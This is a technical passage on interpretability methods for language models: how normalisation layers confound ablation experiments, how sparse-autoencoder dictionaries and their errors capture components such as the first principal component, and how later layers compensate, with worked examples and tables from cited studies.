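A normalised activation is a vector divided by a scale, and an ablation changes both. Four runs separate the two changes:

1. Run the intact model and record the scale of every normalisation layer after the edit, at every token position. In Gemma 2, this includes the layers that normalise each block's output.
2. Run the model with the ablation and record its scales in the same way.
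3. Run the ablation again, but divide by the scales from step 1. This is the frozen-scale control. LayerNorm should still subtract the new mean.
4. Run the model without the ablation, but divide by the scales from step 2.

The content effect is the loss from step 3 minus the loss from step 1, which measures the damage from removing the component while the scale stays fixed. The scale effect is the loss from step 4 minus the loss from step 1 if measured by itself, or the loss from step 2 minus the loss from step 3 if measured after the removal. If the code is correct, running the intact model with its own recorded scales should reproduce the clean loss.

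For example, a final activation x = (6, 2, 0, 0) under RMSNorm has w = 0.9 if the subspace is the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate reduces the scale from √(40/4), or 3.16, to 1. Suppose the model chooses between two words, and n₁ and n₂ are the first two normalised coordinates. We compare a version of the model whose log-odds are 0.5n₁ + 1.5n₂, where the removed component supplies half of the preference, with one whose log-odds are 3n₂, where it supplies none. Both versions give the preferred word a probability of 87% before the removal, and we assume that this word does come next 87% of the time.

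| Vector | Scale | n₁ and n₂ | Loss if the component supplies half | Loss if it supplies none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1.90 and 0.63 | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Ablated | Clean | 0 and 0.63 | 0.451 | 0.387 |
| Clean | Ablated | 6 and 2 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Ablated | Ablated | 0 and 2 | 0.440 | 0.785 |

Ordinary ablation raises the loss by 0.053 nats when the component supplies half of the preference and by 0.398 when it supplies none, so the irrelevant component looks more than seven times as important as the relevant one. With the normalisation scale frozen, the increases are 0.064 and zero. When the component supplies half, the change in scale raises the loss by 0.398 if applied alone but lowers it by 0.011 if applied after the removal, because enlarging the rest of the stream restores some of the lost preference. Since the effect of each change depends on the order, as with restoration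 shares, a report should give all four losses: with neither change, with each alone, and with both.

Freezing only the final normalisation layer shows how much of the damage comes from overconfident logits, while freezing only the earlier ones isolates the effect on attention blocks and MLPs. But freezing also introduces an artefact. At w = 0.97, frozen scales leave the next block with an input 17% of its normal length, so the block's learned biases have far more influence than usual. Step 4 has the opposite problem, enlarging the whole input 5.8 times. The four runs are therefore most informative when w is moderate. For massive activations, a position mean that leaves the scale roughly intact is a gentler test.

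Another control restores the original length of the activation after the ablation:

x″ = (‖x‖/‖x′‖) · x′.

Restoring the length doesn't change the next RMSNorm's output, which is the same for x″ as for x′, so the remaining features are still too large. It does keep later additions from gaining weight. In the earlier example, an addition of length 2 would again make up 4% of the squared length instead of 29%. If restoring the length reduces the damage, some of the damage came from later additions gaining weight. To keep the remaining features at their original size, the replacement value has to supply the missing length inside the subspace. For a subspace of rank two or more, the experimenter can replace Px with the component in the subspace from another text, rescaled to the length of Px. This keeps the token's length and removes the other information in the subspace.

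Normalisation also affects experiments that restore Pe to the reconstruction x̂. Suppose a token has a value of 1,000 along PC1 and the dictionary returns 950. The relative error is small, but because the reconstruction is shorter, normalisation enlarges the token's other features by about 5%. Restoring Pe corrects both the PC1 value and this enlargement. Repeating the x̂ and x̂ + Pe runs with the intact model's normalisation scales shows how much of the gain came from correcting the size of the other features.

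### When the scale is the component's function

Some components work by changing the normalisation scale, so freezing the scale hides that part of their effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) examines entropy neurons, a few neurons in the last MLP with large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding maps about a dozen of the 768 residual-stream directions almost to zero, and entropy neurons write almost entirely along those directions. When such a neuron increases the norm of the residual stream, the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink. The model becomes less certain but usually still prefers the same token.

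Stolfo and colleagues set the activations of six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons from the same layer to their means, one neuron at a time, over 25,600 tokens. They measured the change in loss twice, once with the final normalisation scale free to change and once with it frozen at its clean value. For the random neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, freezing the scale removed much, and sometimes nearly all, of the effect. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2-7B.

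These results are averages of the absolute change in loss, so they show that the neurons alter predictions but not that they lower the average loss. According to Stolfo and colleagues, neurons that reduce confidence raise the loss where the model is right and lower it where the model is wrong. These changes could cancel in an ordinary average. Anyone testing such a component should report both the average change and the average absolute change.

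Dense latents can also act through the normalisation scale. At layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, Sun and colleagues removed the direction of a pair of opposite dense latents that align with the smallest singular directions of the unembedding. This lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, and freezing the RMSNorm scale substantially reduced the effect. A frozen-scale test would therefore make the pair look nearly irrelevant, even though its activation correlated strongly with entropy on ordinary text. Removing other latents aligned with those directions hardly changed the entropy, so alignment alone isn't enough to identify the function.

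The same objection applies to massive activations at earlier layers. A very large component at the first token gives that token a nearly constant direction after normalisation, which attention heads can use to find it. Normalisation also shrinks the token's other features, so heads that attend to it copy little else. Zero ablation undoes both effects, whereas frozen-scale ablation removes the direction but leaves the other features tiny. Frozen-scale ablation therefore preserves part of what lets heads attend to the token with little effect on their output.

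Cancedda's results on generated text are consistent with this account. Filters applied after layer 3 of LLaMA2-13B made the model repeat itself when they removed the large first-token component along with other directions. Cancedda suggests that attention heads may have been copying too much from earlier tokens. The text stayed coherent when the filters spared the component. With the component kept, removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74 nats. However, these filters preserve both the component and its scale, so we can't tell from them which of the two the attention heads need.

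Position-mean ablation helps to interpret a scale effect. If the damage disappears when the experimenter replaces the component with its position mean, only the component's constant contribution to the scale mattered, as may be the case with a massive activation at the first token. If the damage remains after this replacement but disappears when the experimenter also freezes the scale, the component probably carries information that varies between texts and reaches the later layers through the scale. An entropy neuron would produce this pattern, but so would a position mean that happens to distort the scale at some tokens.

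### Models without normalisation layers

A model with no normalisation layers allows an independent check, since removing a component from it can't rescale anything else. Heimersheim made such a model from GPT-2 small by replacing σ with a constant. Researchers also call this freezing, but it differs from the control above, which keeps each token's own clean scale and leaves the intact model unchanged. When Heimersheim replaced σ everywhere at once, the loss stayed far above 20 nats or became undefined. Heimersheim therefore replaced the layers one after another while fine-tuning on about 500 million tokens. The first token and end-of-text tokens had much larger scales and needed a separate constant until late in the process. The best version had a loss of 3.000 nats on web text, compared with 2.966 for an ordinary GPT-2 small fine-tuned in the same way.

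Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. The table shows the extra loss, in nats, relative to the better of the original model and a fine-tuned copy that kept its normalisation layers. The filtered Pile is a mixed corpus that excludes sequences with tokens never found in OpenWebText, the fine-tuning corpus.

| Model | Extra loss on OpenWebText | Extra loss on the filtered Pile |
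|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Further fine-tuning did not close the gap. On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model had an average loss of 130 nats, although its median was 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original. Baroni and colleagues attribute the high average to extreme overconfidence on very few sequences.

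The results in "Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time" better support the claim that a model can learn to do without LayerNorm than the paper's broader conclusion that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activations of three entropy neurons with their means raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm, which confirms that these neurons work through LayerNorm's scale. The version without LayerNorm was also more confident, with an average output entropy of 2.53 nats instead of 2.86, so it hadn't fully replaced what the original used the scale for.

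The conversion also changes the components an experimenter would want to test. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's activation grows to a length of about 3,600, but in the converted model it stays between about 300 and 500, similar to other tokens. Removing PC1 from the converted model would therefore not test the original's PC1. The share of attention heads that give at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell only from 55% to 45%, so the first token can be a sink for many heads even when its activation isn't unusually long.

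Experiments by Kanavalau and colleagues suggest that the final normalisation layer plays a different role from the earlier ones. They trained models of 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch on simple stories and gradually replaced the normalisation layers with fixed rescaling. Replacing all but the final one raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. When they also replaced the final layer, the logits grew rapidly unless a penalty kept the length of the final activation near a target, because a model can lower its loss on correct predictions just by enlarging its logits. With the penalty, the loss was 0.8% to 1.8% above the baseline. This is another reason to freeze the final scale and the earlier ones in separate runs.

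### Dictionaries trained on normalised activations

OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries use normalised units, in which no coordinate can exceed √d, or about 28 in GPT-2 small. This limit helps explain why PC1 distorted these dictionaries' scores so little in Delisle and Tan's comparison.

For zero ablation, editing in normalised units and then undoing the normalisation gives the same result as editing the uncentred stream directly, provided the subspace is the same and the normalisation only rescales. Mean ablation gives a different result because undoing the normalisation multiplies the mean by each token's scale. If the mean coefficient is 2 in normalised units, a token with a scale of 1 receives 2 and a token with a scale of 30 receives 60. The replaced values therefore still indicate which tokens have massive activations, so the ablation is incomplete. Calculating the mean and making the replacement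 in the original units avoids this problem. So does dividing every token's activations by the same constant, as some training code does.

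## Comparing the subspace with the dictionary's own copy of it

Removing a subspace from x does the same damage whether or not the dictionary has learned what the subspace holds, so the experimenter has to remove the dictionary's copy separately to find out whether the dictionary misses it. This is difficult because the copy may be spread over hundreds of latents that also write outside the subspace. Later layers may also compensate for whatever the experimenter removes.

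### A grid of edits

In the example from the start, x = (10, 2, 1), x̂ = (9.5, 1.2, 1), e = (0.5, 0.8, 0) and the subspace is the first coordinate. Suppose two latents are aligned with that coordinate and contribute (5, 4, 0) and (4.5, −3, 0), which sum to q = (9.5, 1, 0). The rest of the dictionary contributes (0, 0.2, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, the table replaces whatever is removed with zero. A real experiment would use its position mean.

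| What the experimenter removes | Edited activation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The whole component | x − Px | (0, 2, 1) |
| The dictionary's copy | x − Px̂ | (0.5, 2, 1) |
| The part the dictionary missed | x − Pe | (9.5, 2, 1) |
| The aligned latents | x − q | (0.5, 1, 1) |
| The aligned latents, inside the subspace only | x − Pq | (0.5, 2, 1) |
| The aligned latents, outside the subspace only | x − (I − P)q | (10, 1, 1) |

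All six edits start from the intact activation, so the experimenter can subtract the same clean loss from each result. The next table gives likely interpretations of the main patterns. In it, "high" means that an edit does more damage than a matched control.

| Px removed | Px̂ removed | Pe removed | Aligned latents removed | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | High | The model depends on the component, and the dictionary has it |
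| High | Low | High | Low | The model depends on a part that the dictionary missed |
| High | Low | Low | Low | Either part is enough by itself |
| High | High | Low | Low | The dictionary has the component, mostly in latents outside the chosen set |
| Low | Low | Low | High | The latents matter for what they write outside the subspace |
| Low | High | High | High or low | Px̂ and Pe offset each other, and removing one leaves an abnormal value |
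| Low | Low | Low | Low | The model doesn't use the component, or it compensates for the loss |

Suppose later layers respond only to whether a coordinate exceeds 3, and x̂ and e each supply 5 of its 10 units. Removing either part leaves the coordinate at 5 and has no effect, but removing both takes it to 0 and changes the response. In the offsetting case, the coordinate might be 1 in x, 15 in x̂ and −14 in e. Removing the whole component then moves it from 1 to 0, while removing only Pe moves it from 1 to 15.

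Finding information in e isn't enough to put a component in the second row. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* left open what the error contains, and *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* shows that it can contain a good deal of information. The latter paper trained detectors on either x̂ or e to tell whether a document had been in a model's fine-tuning data. The detectors did better on e in all ten combinations of model and dictionary, and the activation's norm, the document's length and its word counts did not account for the pattern. However, a detector can pick up a signal that the model's later layers don't use, and only removing Pe tests whether they use it.

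### The first principal component in eight models

Two of Delisle and Tan's experiments described earlier fill in much of the grid for PC1. In one, they replaced PC1 with its global mean in the intact model. In the other, they removed from the reconstruction either the latents above their alignment cut-off or only the part of those latents along PC1. Their dictionaries reconstruct activations with the mean already subtracted, so removing that part also leaves PC1 near its global mean. The table gives the rise in loss in nats, calculated from their figures.

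| Model | Aligned latents | PC1 removed from x | PC1 part of the latents removed from x̂ | Whole latents removed from x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 585 | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.977 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 352 | 0.330 | 0.348 | 1.193 |
| GPT-2 | 455 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 2.385 |
| Pythia-160M | 486 | 0.223 | 0.224 | 1.202 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 713 | 0.545 | 0.572 | 1.041 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 114 | 0.411 | 0.421 | 0.588 |
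| Llama-3.1-8B | 935 | 2.010 | 2.148 | 2.626 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 141 | 5.865 | 6.114 | 7.719 |

The two PC1 edits agree within 7% in every model, although the damage ranges from 0.2 to 6 nats. The aligned latents therefore carry practically all of what later layers use from PC1, so the dictionary doesn't miss PC1 in any of these models. This is the pattern in the first row of the grid.

In Gemma-2-2B, removing the whole latents does more than five times as much damage as removing PC1, because the 585 latents also write a great deal outside that direction. Using that figure as the importance of PC1 would therefore mostly measure other content. The cut-off is partly responsible, since Delisle and Tan calculate that about 13% of random directions would pass it.

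### Why removing one latent can do more damage than removing them all

A dictionary can rebuild a single direction exactly from latents that mostly point elsewhere. Delisle and Tan prove this with a construction for x = av, where v is a unit vector and a is a number that varies between tokens. They choose a unit vector u at right angles to v and give two latents the directions

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u and d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u.

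When a is positive, both latents have activation a/(2 cos θ). Their parts along v add up to a, and their parts along u cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect. (Two more latents with the opposite directions handle negative a.)

Now let a = 10 and cos θ = 0.1, so that each latent has only 1% of its squared length along v. Each activation is 50. Removing both latents moves the reconstruction by 10, the size of the signal. Removing one moves it by 50, of which 5 is along v and 49.7 is along u, where the original activation had no component. The squared error from removing one latent is a²/(4 cos² θ), which grows without bound as the latents become orthogonal to v.

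The vector u is arbitrary, so there are infinitely many exact solutions. Another training run could use a different vector at right angles to both v and u, and its latents would have a cosine of only 0.01 with these. The TopK objective scores all these solutions equally because it limits the number of active latents but not the size of their activations. Adding a penalty on the sum of the activations should favour a single latent along v, which needs an activation of 10, over the pair, which needs 100 in total. Delisle and Tan tried this penalty on GPT-2. The share of the 50 most damaging latents that recurred in another training run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active latents and the reconstruction error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%.

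Real dictionaries also reconstruct everything else in x, so cancellation is a matter of degree. Delisle and Tan measure it with the ratio

C = (sum of the squared lengths of the latents' separate contributions outside PC1) / (squared length of their combined contribution outside PC1),

with both quantities summed over tokens. Contributions at right angles to each other give a ratio of 1. In the example with three coordinates, the two aligned latents contribute 4 and −3 outside the subspace, so C = (16 + 9)/1 = 25. For the latents aligned with PC1, the ratio ranged from 1.93 in Gemma-2-9B to 456.6 in Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 0.89 to 0.99 for random sets of the same size. In Qwen, the combined contribution outside PC1 is therefore about 21 times shorter than it would be if the separate contributions were at right angles.

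Single-latent ablations in these models mostly measure the broken cancellation. Delisle and Tan took the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage in each model. For each latent separately, they removed either its whole contribution or only the part outside PC1. Summed over the 50 latents, removing only the part outside PC1 did between 71% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 107% (Gemma-2-9B) as much damage as removing the whole contribution. In GPT-2 the figure was 97.5%, even though this edit left the reconstruction of PC1 untouched. A figure above 100% means that removing the PC1 part as well slightly reduced the damage.

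The proportion outside PC1 doesn't by itself prove cancellation, since an ordinary latent unrelated to PC1 would score 100%. Ordinary latents are the more likely explanation in the Gemma models, where they make up most of the most damaging latents. An experiment on grammar helps separate the cases. Delisle and Tan selected five of the top 50 latents and set them to the values they take in a sentence with a singular subject instead of a plural one, or the reverse. They counted a success if this made the model switch between "is" and "are", but using values from a sentence in which only another noun had changed did not.

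With the most damaging latents, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. First excluding every latent with more than 1% of its squared length along PC1 raised the rates to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%. In Gemma-2-2B the rate was 64% to 65% either way. So the latents that look most important in the first three models are of little use for changing this behaviour, although removing any one of them disrupts the model.

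### Resampling a single latent

Setting a latent to zero is a poor choice if the latent is half of a cancelling pair, and a realistic replacement value might work better. Delisle and Tan compared three ways of drawing a replacement from the latent's activations on other articles. Marginal resampling replaces the activation at every token with a random draw, which may be zero. Support-preserving resampling leaves zeros unchanged and replaces each positive activation with another positive one. The third method does the same but draws each replacement from a similar position in the text.

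They ranked latents by the resulting damage and counted how many of the top 50 recurred in a dictionary trained with another seed. A latent counted as recurring if the second dictionary had a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7.

| Model | Zero | Marginal | Support-preserving | Also matched by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 4.0% | 83.0% | 87.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% | 42.5% |
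| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 8.0% | 96.5% | 97.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 0.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 73.0% | 90.0% | 92.5% |

Marginal resampling is no better than setting latents to zero. A latent that is active only at massive activations usually receives a zero there, and occasionally receives a huge value at an ordinary word. Support-preserving resampling keeps the latent active at the same tokens as before. In Llama-3.1-8B, the latents that reconstruct PC1 are active almost only at the beginning-of-sequence token, where x is the same in every text, so the new value is probably almost identical to the old one. Resampling these latents therefore does little damage, and they drop out of the top 50.

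In Pythia-1.4B, most of the top 50 still fail to recur even with position matching. Some activations there presumably vary enough between tokens that a mismatched value breaks the cancellation. (Except in the three smallest models, Delisle and Tan resampled only a subset of latents, such as 644 of 5,098 in Qwen.)

The rule of drawing all values from one donor token also applies to groups of latents. Suppose the two latents in the construction always have equal activations, 50 on some tokens and 100 on others. If separate draws give one latent 50 and the other 100, the reconstruction gains a component of length 49.7 along u that the dictionary never produces by itself.

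### The rank-24 component in Gemma-2-2B

Deng and colleagues compared the component absorbed by their rank-24 bottleneck with its sparse copy at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They used BatchTopK dictionaries, which apply the limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens, and Matryoshka dictionaries, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. With either kind, the bottleneck improved both classification from a few latents and edits that target a single classifier, at the same sparsity. They then removed the component and, separately, the sparse latents most aligned with it.

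Converting their cross-entropy ratios to nats again assumes the clean loss of 2.94 that Neuronpedia lists. The table also includes the loss Neuronpedia lists for ablating the entire activation.

| Edit | Cross-entropy multiplied by | Loss after the edit, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-24 component removed | 7.5 | 22.1 |
| Whole activation ablated | 4.2 | 12.4 |
| 787 most aligned latents removed | 2.9 | 8.5 |
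| Top 24 principal components removed | 2.8 | 8.2 |

Removing 787 latents does much less damage than removing the component. Deng and colleagues conclude from this that the component is causally necessary and that sparse dictionaries encode it redundantly. They call the component a computational scaffold.

The 7.5-fold figure is the weak point because, unless the clean loss on the test text was unusually low, it implies a higher loss than guessing uniformly would give, which suggests confident errors. The comparison with ablating the whole activation supports this, since removing 24 of 2,304 directions can't remove more information than removing all of them.

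Three other checks require information beyond the ratios, and the most important is the replacement value. PC1 can point nearly the same way as the mean activation (the cosine was 0.949 in Pythia-1.4B), so replacing it with zero could raise the loss much more than replacing it with its mean. At layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, replacing PC1 with its global mean multiplied the loss by only 1.06. The 2.8-fold rise for 24 principal components must therefore come from the other 23 directions, a more damaging replacement value, or a difference in text or layer.

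The change in length matters too. In Delisle and Tan's measurements at layer 13, PC1 held about 78% of the variance, and PC1 plus the next 64 components held about 89%, so the share held by the top 24 must lie between these figures. If the same share of squared length disappeared at every token, RMSNorm would enlarge the remainder by a factor of two to three. The enlargement probably varies widely from token to token, because massive activations supply much of the variance. The last check is therefore to measure the loss with the first position left unedited. In the earlier position-mean experiment on this model, letting each position keep its own average value removed more than 98% of PC1's effect.

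Another problem with the comparison is that the sparse latents seem to fall short only when we measure them against the bottleneck. Removing the 787 latents did about as much damage as removing the top 24 principal components, which Deng and colleagues describe as geometrically near-identical to their component. By that measure the sparse copy looks complete, and the bottleneck's 7.5 needs explaining.

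But the match between 2.9 and 2.8 could also be a coincidence. As the PC1 results showed, aligned latents in Gemma-2-2B write a lot outside the subspace, so some of the damage from removing the 787 is unrelated to the component. Removing them may also leave some of the component behind. If 60 other latents each have activation 10 and a cosine of 0.05 with some direction in the subspace, together they can write 30 units along it.

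The fair comparison removes only Pq, the aligned latents' contribution inside the subspace, where P is the projector onto the directions the bottleneck writes to. The experimenter would also report what fraction of Px these latents account for. A high fraction would make all three edits comparable, while a low one would support the claim that many other latents share the component.

The classification results agree with the loss results and have similar gaps. Removing the component reduced MMLU topic classification to chance, but removing 2,048 latents aligned with topics left it virtually unchanged. This is good evidence that topic information doesn't depend on those latents. It is less clear whether it depends on the component, because interpreting that result requires knowing whether the classifier was retrained after the edit. A classifier fitted to intact activations can fail just because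 its input has shifted. One retrained on the remaining 2,280 dimensions should fall to chance only if every topic has the same average activation there, which would be surprising for a subspace chosen to reduce reconstruction error. PC1 alone seems to contribute nothing to classification, since removing it from Gemma-2-2B's activations, as in Qwen, didn't make Delisle and Tan's text classifiers less accurate.

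### SAE errors in an agreement circuit

In a different experiment, posted online as an informal study, researchers examined which later latents the dictionary's errors feed into. They ran Gemma-2-2B on prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". They used the sparse feature circuits method of Marks and colleagues, which treats every latent and every SAE error as a separate node. A node's importance is the change in the model's preference between the two verb forms when the node's value is replaced with its value from a matched prompt with the other grammatical number.

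Ablating the residual-stream errors did far more damage to the circuit than ablating the errors of the attention and MLP dictionaries. Restoring a few important latents in later layers while the errors stayed ablated removed most of the damage. This suggests the model needs the errors to compute those latents. The errors may hold intermediate results that the earlier dictionaries have no latents for.

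The measure of success needs some care. A circuit's faithfulness is

F = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the preference for the correct verb, and each term replaces every node outside the named set with its mean. The denominator is close to zero on prompts where the model itself is unsure, and a few such prompts can dominate the average. For a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, average faithfulness was 0.83 on all 50,538 prompts but 0.53 on the 16,433 where the model strongly preferred the correct verb. Even on these, the circuit worked well about half of the time and failed almost completely otherwise. Dividing the summed numerators by the summed denominators, as with restoration shares, would avoid the instability without discarding two thirds of the prompts.

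A commenter objected that the errors might matter even if the reconstruction is missing no information, because without them later MLPs receive an input unlike any natural activation and may fail to compute the latents. The commenter proposed repeating the experiment separately with the linear and nonlinear parts of the error, as Engels and colleagues define them. If only the nonlinear part mattered, the error would probably just be keeping the activation natural. If the linear part mattered, it might contain features that span several dimensions but have small norms, which a dictionary gains little by learning.

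One of the researchers replied that copying only the errors from the matched prompt makes the model favour the other verb. If the errors only kept the activation natural, copying them would not be expected to have this effect. The commenter agreed that the result weakens the objection but said both explanations could be partly true.

I find the reply more persuasive than the restoration result it defends. Restoring latents that encode the subject's number gives the model the answer, so it would probably recover no matter why it originally failed. Copying the errors shows that they carry information about the prompt, but neither experiment shows that this information is low-rank. Copying only Pe from the matched prompt, while increasing the rank of P, would test that.

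### Compensation by later layers

If removing a component barely changes the loss, the model may still use it in normal operation, because self-repair (also called the Hydra effect) can hide the damage. Self-repair can come from rescaling in normalisation layers or from later components changing their outputs.

Suppose a component raises the correct word's logit by 2, and a later attention head that is normally inactive adds 1.5 when the component is missing. Removing the component then lowers the logit by only 0.5. If we repeat the removal but hold that head's output at its value from the intact model, the logit falls by the full 2. Both figures are correct, but 0.5 is the effect of deleting the component, and 2 is how much the model relied on it before the deletion.

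Measuring components one at a time makes this easy to overlook. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) treats activation patching as an estimate of a component's natural indirect effect, which is the change in the outcome when only that component takes the value it would have had under another input. This estimate can hide interactions when several components carry the same influence. For example, two duplicates that are each sufficient both have an effect of zero, even if the model fails when both are removed.

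*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) looks for such cases among latents that respond to a single token. It removes one latent's contribution and counts a recovery if the latent's token stays within about twice its original rank in the model's predictions. The paper describes one group of results, from the Llama Scope dictionaries, as locally redundant. A recovery could mean that other latents write the same signal at the same layer or that later layers rebuild it, and the rank alone doesn't show which.

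Several components can also write the same direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing PC1 from the output of the layer 1 MLP did severe damage, as shown earlier, but when Delisle and Tan removed it from the output of the layer 10 MLP, the loss stayed the same to three decimal places. Someone who had tested only layer 10 would have concluded that the direction was irrelevant.

When the experimenter edits the residual stream at every position, later layers can recover the missing information only from (I − P)x, because everything earlier layers computed reaches them through the edited activations. If the experimenter edits only one position, later layers can also get the information from other tokens through attention. One way to test whether (I − P)x contains the information is to train a predictor of Px from it and check the predictor on new text. For principal components, the predictor has to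 be nonlinear, because their coefficients are uncorrelated with the rest of the activation by construction. If the predictor succeeds, the component was at least partly redundant before the edit, but the existing later layers may not use that redundancy.

To see whether later layers write the component back, the experimenter can record Px at those layers with and without the edit. If the difference shrinks from layer to layer, something is restoring the component. Removing the subspace again after every later block prevents this repair, and a much larger rise in loss than from a single removal suggests that the repair was hiding the component's importance. Repeated removal only makes sense across layers that share the subspace, such as layers 10 to 22 for the dense latents of Gemma-2-2B. It also deletes anything new that later blocks write there, so the experimenter has to run the same schedule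 of edits on a matched control subspace.
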